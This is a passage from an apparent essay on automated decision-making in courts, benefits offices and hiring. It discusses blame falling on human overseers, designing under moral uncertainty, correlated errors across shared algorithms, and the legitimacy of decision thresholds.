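Putting a person in the loop can leave that person taking the blame for what a machine did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

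In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people who relied on one bored driver to make up for unfinished software.

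The official with 400 refusals a day to sign deserves less blame. Suppose that 2 per cent of the machine's refusals are wrong, or eight a day, and that she needs 20 minutes to check a file properly. In eight hours she can check 24 files. If she picks them at random, she will find about one wrong refusal every two days and sign about fifteen others. She could not have prevented most of these mistakes, but the manager who set her daily target could have.

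Fear of blame also affects how reviewers decide. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor had received treatment advice from an AI and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, they tended to judge following the advice more reasonable than rejecting it. This is partly sensible, since standard care is usually safer. But an official who expects others to judge her the same way has a reason to agree with the machine even when she suspects it is wrong, because if she overrules it and is mistaken, she alone is responsible. An employer could weaken this incentive by recording how long she had for each file and what she could see, and by holding the manager responsible for errors she had no real chance of finding.

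## Choosing the standard, and deciding every case the same way

An office that wants to hold managers responsible for wrong decisions has to know which decisions were wrong. Anyone making the better-decision argument has to know this too, because its first premise is that a way of deciding is better the closer its outcomes come to the correct ones. This is easy enough for missed court dates, but for many other decisions, the people who commission a machine may not know the correct outcome even when they have all the facts.

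### Building a machine without knowing what is right

Cox's argument about judges' reasons removed an advantage that people seemed to have over machines. The second half of *Hardwiring Hercules?* uses the same normative uncertainty to argue against machines. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge, who has unlimited ability and always finds the right answer. Cox argues that people who promise a better decision assume that designers know what "better" means, or can just pick an answer and build it in if they don't.

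Normative uncertainty means being unsure what is right, which can happen to someone choosing alone, so it is not the same as disagreement. It also differs from the engineering problem of getting a machine to do what people want, because an uncertain designer doesn't know what to ask for. Cox describes a children's programme in which the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean the playroom again, and it puts them in the bin. This is the engineering problem, since the children knew what they wanted but expressed it badly.

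One of Cox's two reasons why designers should not simply pick the likeliest view is that doing so can risk a mistake for no benefit. Suppose they are 51 per cent confident in a theory that allows a ruling for either side, and 49 per cent confident in a theory that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories permit a ruling for the plaintiff, but a machine built on the likelier theory alone might still rule for the defendant.

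The other reason is that picking one view ignores how much harm is done if that view is wrong. Suppose a benefits office has overpaid 1,000 families through its own mistakes and wants a program to decide who must repay. Its lawyers are 60 per cent confident that fairness to taxpayers requires every family to repay, and 40 per cent confident that families who spent the money in good faith owe nothing. Excusing a family that ought to repay does 1 unit of harm. Collecting from a family that owes nothing also does 1 unit of harm in 900 of the cases, but in the other 100 the family would lose its home, which the lawyers count as 20 units.

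| Rule built into the program | Harm if all should repay (60%) | Harm if none should (40%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always collect | 0 | 2,900 | 1,160 |
| Never collect | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Collect unless the family would lose its home | 100 | 900 | 420 |

The rule that follows the more likely view does the most expected harm. The rule with an exception for homes does the least, even though it matches neither view and so is certain to treat some families wrongly. In general, the office should excuse a family whenever collecting wrongly would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as excusing wrongly, because the expected harms are equal at that ratio (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1).

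This gives Cox a new version of the complaint that machines do not treat people as individuals. On the view more likely to be right, the loss of a home makes no difference to what a family owes. A program built on that view would ignore the loss, while a judge who took the other view seriously would take it into account.

But if someone thinks of the exception for homes beforehand, a programmer can write it as easily as the rule to always collect. Cox's argument therefore counts against designers who build in a single theory, and much less against machines in general. It is strongest where unforeseen facts can change what is at stake. Cox accepts that people, too, should sometimes decide in advance. Drivers who resolve never to swerve for squirrels do better than those who follow their instincts, although the rule won't help them when they meet a kangaroo. Cox would therefore have us ask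 how many cases to settle at once, instead of whether a person or a machine is better.

### Machines that weigh several views

Some computer scientists already design systems that start out unsure what people want, act cautiously and ask questions. Cox thinks such systems might be suitable even for courts, as long as they work in conversation with people. The benefits program could send an official the cases of the 100 families who might lose their homes. This would help if the official could find out more about each family, but she may be as unsure as the lawyers about whether an honest family owes the money.

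The office could instead enter its confidence in each view and the harm of each kind of mistake, and let the program work out every case. This would answer Cox's objection to picking one view. However, the calculation needs a common scale for comparing harms across views, and Cox says nobody has solved this problem. On one view, hardship may be weighed against public money, while on another the state must never take money from an honest family, whatever the benefit. If the designers represent "never" by an infinite amount of harm, the second view will determine every decision, however little confidence they have in it. Any finite number misrepresents that view. Human judges have no better method, so the lack of a common scale isn't a reason to prefer them.

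Cox is mostly writing about machines whose designers specify the rules or the goal completely. A language model can discuss both views of a debt and take account of a threatened eviction even if the form has no box for it. But Katz and Zamir's models seldom balanced law against justice. Researchers could test newer models by giving them the same debt case with and without the threat of eviction and checking whether their answers change.

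A program that weighs moral views also uses the same weights for everyone. Officials with different degrees of confidence would treat similar families differently, which is noise. But if they all rely on one program, and its designers give a view a weight of 60 per cent when the arguments justify only 30, the office will wrongly require all 900 families who would keep their homes to repay.

### One error, repeated everywhere

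Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same system, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so comparing error rates would not reveal the difference.

Researchers call this situation monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts that Kyle Behm, the applicant who scored "red" on a personality test, eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same algorithm.

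A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent or because its criterion serves no purpose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes, which is consistent but still arbitrary. A machine can likewise make hiring consistent and still use a pointless criterion.

Creel and Hellman, who drew this distinction in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that one employer's pointless criterion does not wrong the applicants it excludes. An employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently, though it may not break promises about its criteria or reject people for their race. The moral problem begins when many employers use the same criterion and so shut someone out of much of the job market. Governments have stricter duties. Creel and Hellman accept that criminal courts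 owe people accuracy, and a refugee surely has grounds to complain about even one refusal based on a pointless criterion.

Competition between suppliers may not prevent shared errors, because rival companies that train their systems on the same records can all mistake the same coincidence in those records for a real pattern. Creel and Hellman describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE". The ambulance's scanner stamped that word on its images, and patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance.

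Different systems tend to reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated job market in which each of 20 firms was open only to its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent were.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) asked ten language models to choose between invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model twice, once after its initial training on large amounts of text and once after its developer had trained it further to behave as users want. The further training raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Some of the added agreement was an improvement, because the finished models paid more attention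 to applicants' skills. But they were also 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, and the share rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real job applications in the records of pymetrics, a company whose software scores people on how they play online games. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 per cent failed the software's screening for all four. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have failed all four. In a simulation, applicants needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

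These figures count all rejections, including correct ones. Ten employers who judge independently and well will all reject someone who is unsuited to all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment with 108 large American companies, rejections looked independent. But that experiment used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to reject.

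Hedden and Raghavan have a more basic objection to the example of the ten employers. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a system. If they do share one, the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate and the next firm hires the second. A shared system changes who misses out but not how many people do, and it may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

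This reply works less well for decisions by the state, because a court can release any number of defendants, and refusing one refugee does not oblige the next judge to accept another. Using the same system for the first decision and the appeal can also make the appeal worthless. If a tribunal wrongly refuses 10 per cent of good claims, and an independent appeal body makes mistakes at the same rate, only 1 per cent of good claims fail twice. If both use the same system and the same file, all 10 per cent fail twice. A government that automates first decisions therefore has a strong reason to give appeals to people, or at least to a system built from different data.

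Sharing a system can also waste information. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in 2021 with a model of two firms that hire one after the other. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of candidates or a somewhat more accurate ranking available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whichever ranking the other uses, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings. When the rankings are separate, the second firm may notice a good candidate whom the first firm's ranking placed too low.

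Hedden and Raghavan note that the loss in this model is modest. In their simulations, a shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately. Averaging works here for the same reason that it works with the sentences of several judges. But someone has to keep producing the separate estimates, which may cost more than the shared system saves.

### What disagreement is good for

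When judges disagree, they show where the law is unclear. A losing party can point to a different ruling in a similar case, and a higher court can settle the question. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) argues that law adapts to new circumstances through this kind of uncertainty. A judge can extend an old rule to facts that nobody foresaw, and one new precedent can overturn earlier ones. The paper cites Binns's point that in machine learning a new case only adds to the data and may not change how the system treats similar cases. This is a problem mainly for systems that learn from past outcomes, since a court could tell a language model that the new precedent is binding.

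Variation in human decisions also produces evidence that a program can learn from. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) explains this with a mathematical model of hiring. Suppose a recruiter prefers one type of applicant, although another type does better on the job test. If the recruiter never tests the second type, the records contain no trace of the mistake, and a program trained on them will repeat it. But suppose that on a few days the recruiter departs from habit and tests 50 of the second type, and 35 pass, compared with half of the favoured type. This inconsistency works as an accidental experiment, from which a program can learn that the second type is better. In the model, machines correct human bias only if people are noisy enough, and otherwise they preserve it or make it worse.

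The New York bail study depended on the same kind of accident, in that some judges were more lenient than others. If a program had jailed everyone above a single risk threshold, nobody would have learned how those people behaved when released. A court could use such a program for twenty years without discovering that it was jailing a harmless group, because nobody in that group would be released and have the chance to return to court.

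Noise is still unfair to the people who suffer from it. Giving an extortionist 20 years instead of 3 reveals that judges disagree, but Partridge and Eldridge showed the same thing with hypothetical sentences. Courts can publish disagreement without letting it determine the outcome of a case. Several judges, or several systems trained on different data, could consider each difficult case, with a fixed rule for combining their answers. The court could publish the minority view as a dissent, which the losing party could use on appeal.

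Planned experiments can replace the accidental ones, and Cowgill says they are much more efficient. Suppose that 1,000 defendants a year score just above the threshold for jail. A court could release 50 of them at random and see how many return for their court dates. Some might not, but nobody would go to jail because of the experiment. Chance would still decide who was released, and the other 950 could complain that they were not chosen. But everyone would know the odds, and the court could end the experiment once it had its answer.

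A judge with an unusual reading of a statute may raise a question that experimenters hadn't thought to test. Lawyers can raise such questions too, if the court has a procedure for hearing them. The chance of finding such questions is a reason for people to keep arguing about the law, but a defendant's sentence doesn't have to depend on which judge is working that day.

### Who sets the standard

Choosing a standard means judging how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Suppose a program jails defendants whose probability of missing court, *p*, is above a threshold, and that jailing a defendant who would have come back is *w* times as bad as a missed court date. If we count only these two harms, the program should jail a defendant only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*, which puts the threshold at *w*/(1 + *w*). A threshold of 25 per cent is therefore right if a needless detention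 is a third as bad as a missed court date, and 75 per cent is right if it is three times as bad. Even in the riskiest group that the New York program identified, little more than half of those released missed court, so the higher threshold would have jailed hardly anyone.

Voters can remove legislators who make this trade-off badly, but legislators often leave it vague. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that programmers who have to turn a vague policy into code may make the policy themselves. Software also limits which facts can count. One system for deciding who qualified for a carer included a question about foot problems, and an assessor answered no for one applicant because the applicant was an amputee.

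Employers and their suppliers choose the standard used in hiring. For each job, pymetrics trained its software on how at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the games, so applicants counted as suitable if they resembled those staff. The company also chose how to measure fairness. Its researchers combined the applications for all positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as the guidelines require, and found such a gap against Black applicants in about one position in ten.

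Courts can review individual decisions, but Markou doubts that they can easily review the choices that shape them. When an office automates its decisions, discretion shifts to choosing the data, setting the thresholds and deciding how to treat exceptions. Officials then ask whether a claimant fits a category rather than whether the category is the right one to use, and a successful appeal may leave the category unchanged.

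In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order where practically every legal question has an instant and just answer. Markou replies that hearings, reasons and appeals take time because people need time to contest and revise the rules. Markou calls this "structured friction" and argues that a legal order without it would no longer be law.

That conclusion depends on how we define law. Someone who has waited two years for a benefit might gladly accept a quick and fair answer that doesn't count as law under Markou's definition, and Markou admits that existing courts are slow, expensive and unequal. The worry about thresholds doesn't depend on the definition, though. If nobody can challenge a threshold, an office can handle every appeal correctly and still be wrong about thousands of people. A legislature could meet much of this objection by making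 offices publish their thresholds with reasons and letting people challenge a threshold directly. It could also set each threshold to expire unless legislators renew it.

Good results may not be enough to make a standard legitimate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher compares rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Even if a small group of experts would govern better than elected politicians, other citizens could reasonably object to decisions they can't take part in or understand. Danaher thinks complex algorithms invite the same objection. The objection also applies to some human government, since few citizens can follow the tax code, but they can at least vote for the people who write it.

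Lazar separates what people do with power from how they use it and whether they are entitled to it. A company that secretly changed a court's bail threshold might reduce both detention and missed court dates, but defendants could still ask who gave it the right. The argument that machines make better decisions is about results, so it doesn't show that the company had that right. A statute could supply the authority, but only if the legislators chose the threshold or knew what they were approving.

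Legislators also need people who can tell when a standard has gone wrong. Cox warns that reliance on machines erodes the skills people need for exceptional cases, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI. Judges could also lose their sense of what a just outcome is, because they develop it partly by deciding cases and defending their decisions to colleagues. Lawyers who have only checked a machine's rulings may come to treat its usual answer as the correct one, in which case any test they design will confirm that the machine is right.

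The random samples used to test whether people still improve on a machine could also keep judges in practice. If judges decided 50 of every 1,000 cases and got 10 per cent of them wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the machine, there would be two or three more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. The court could avoid these extra errors by letting the machine's ruling stand and using the judge's only as a check, but judges who knew this might take less care.
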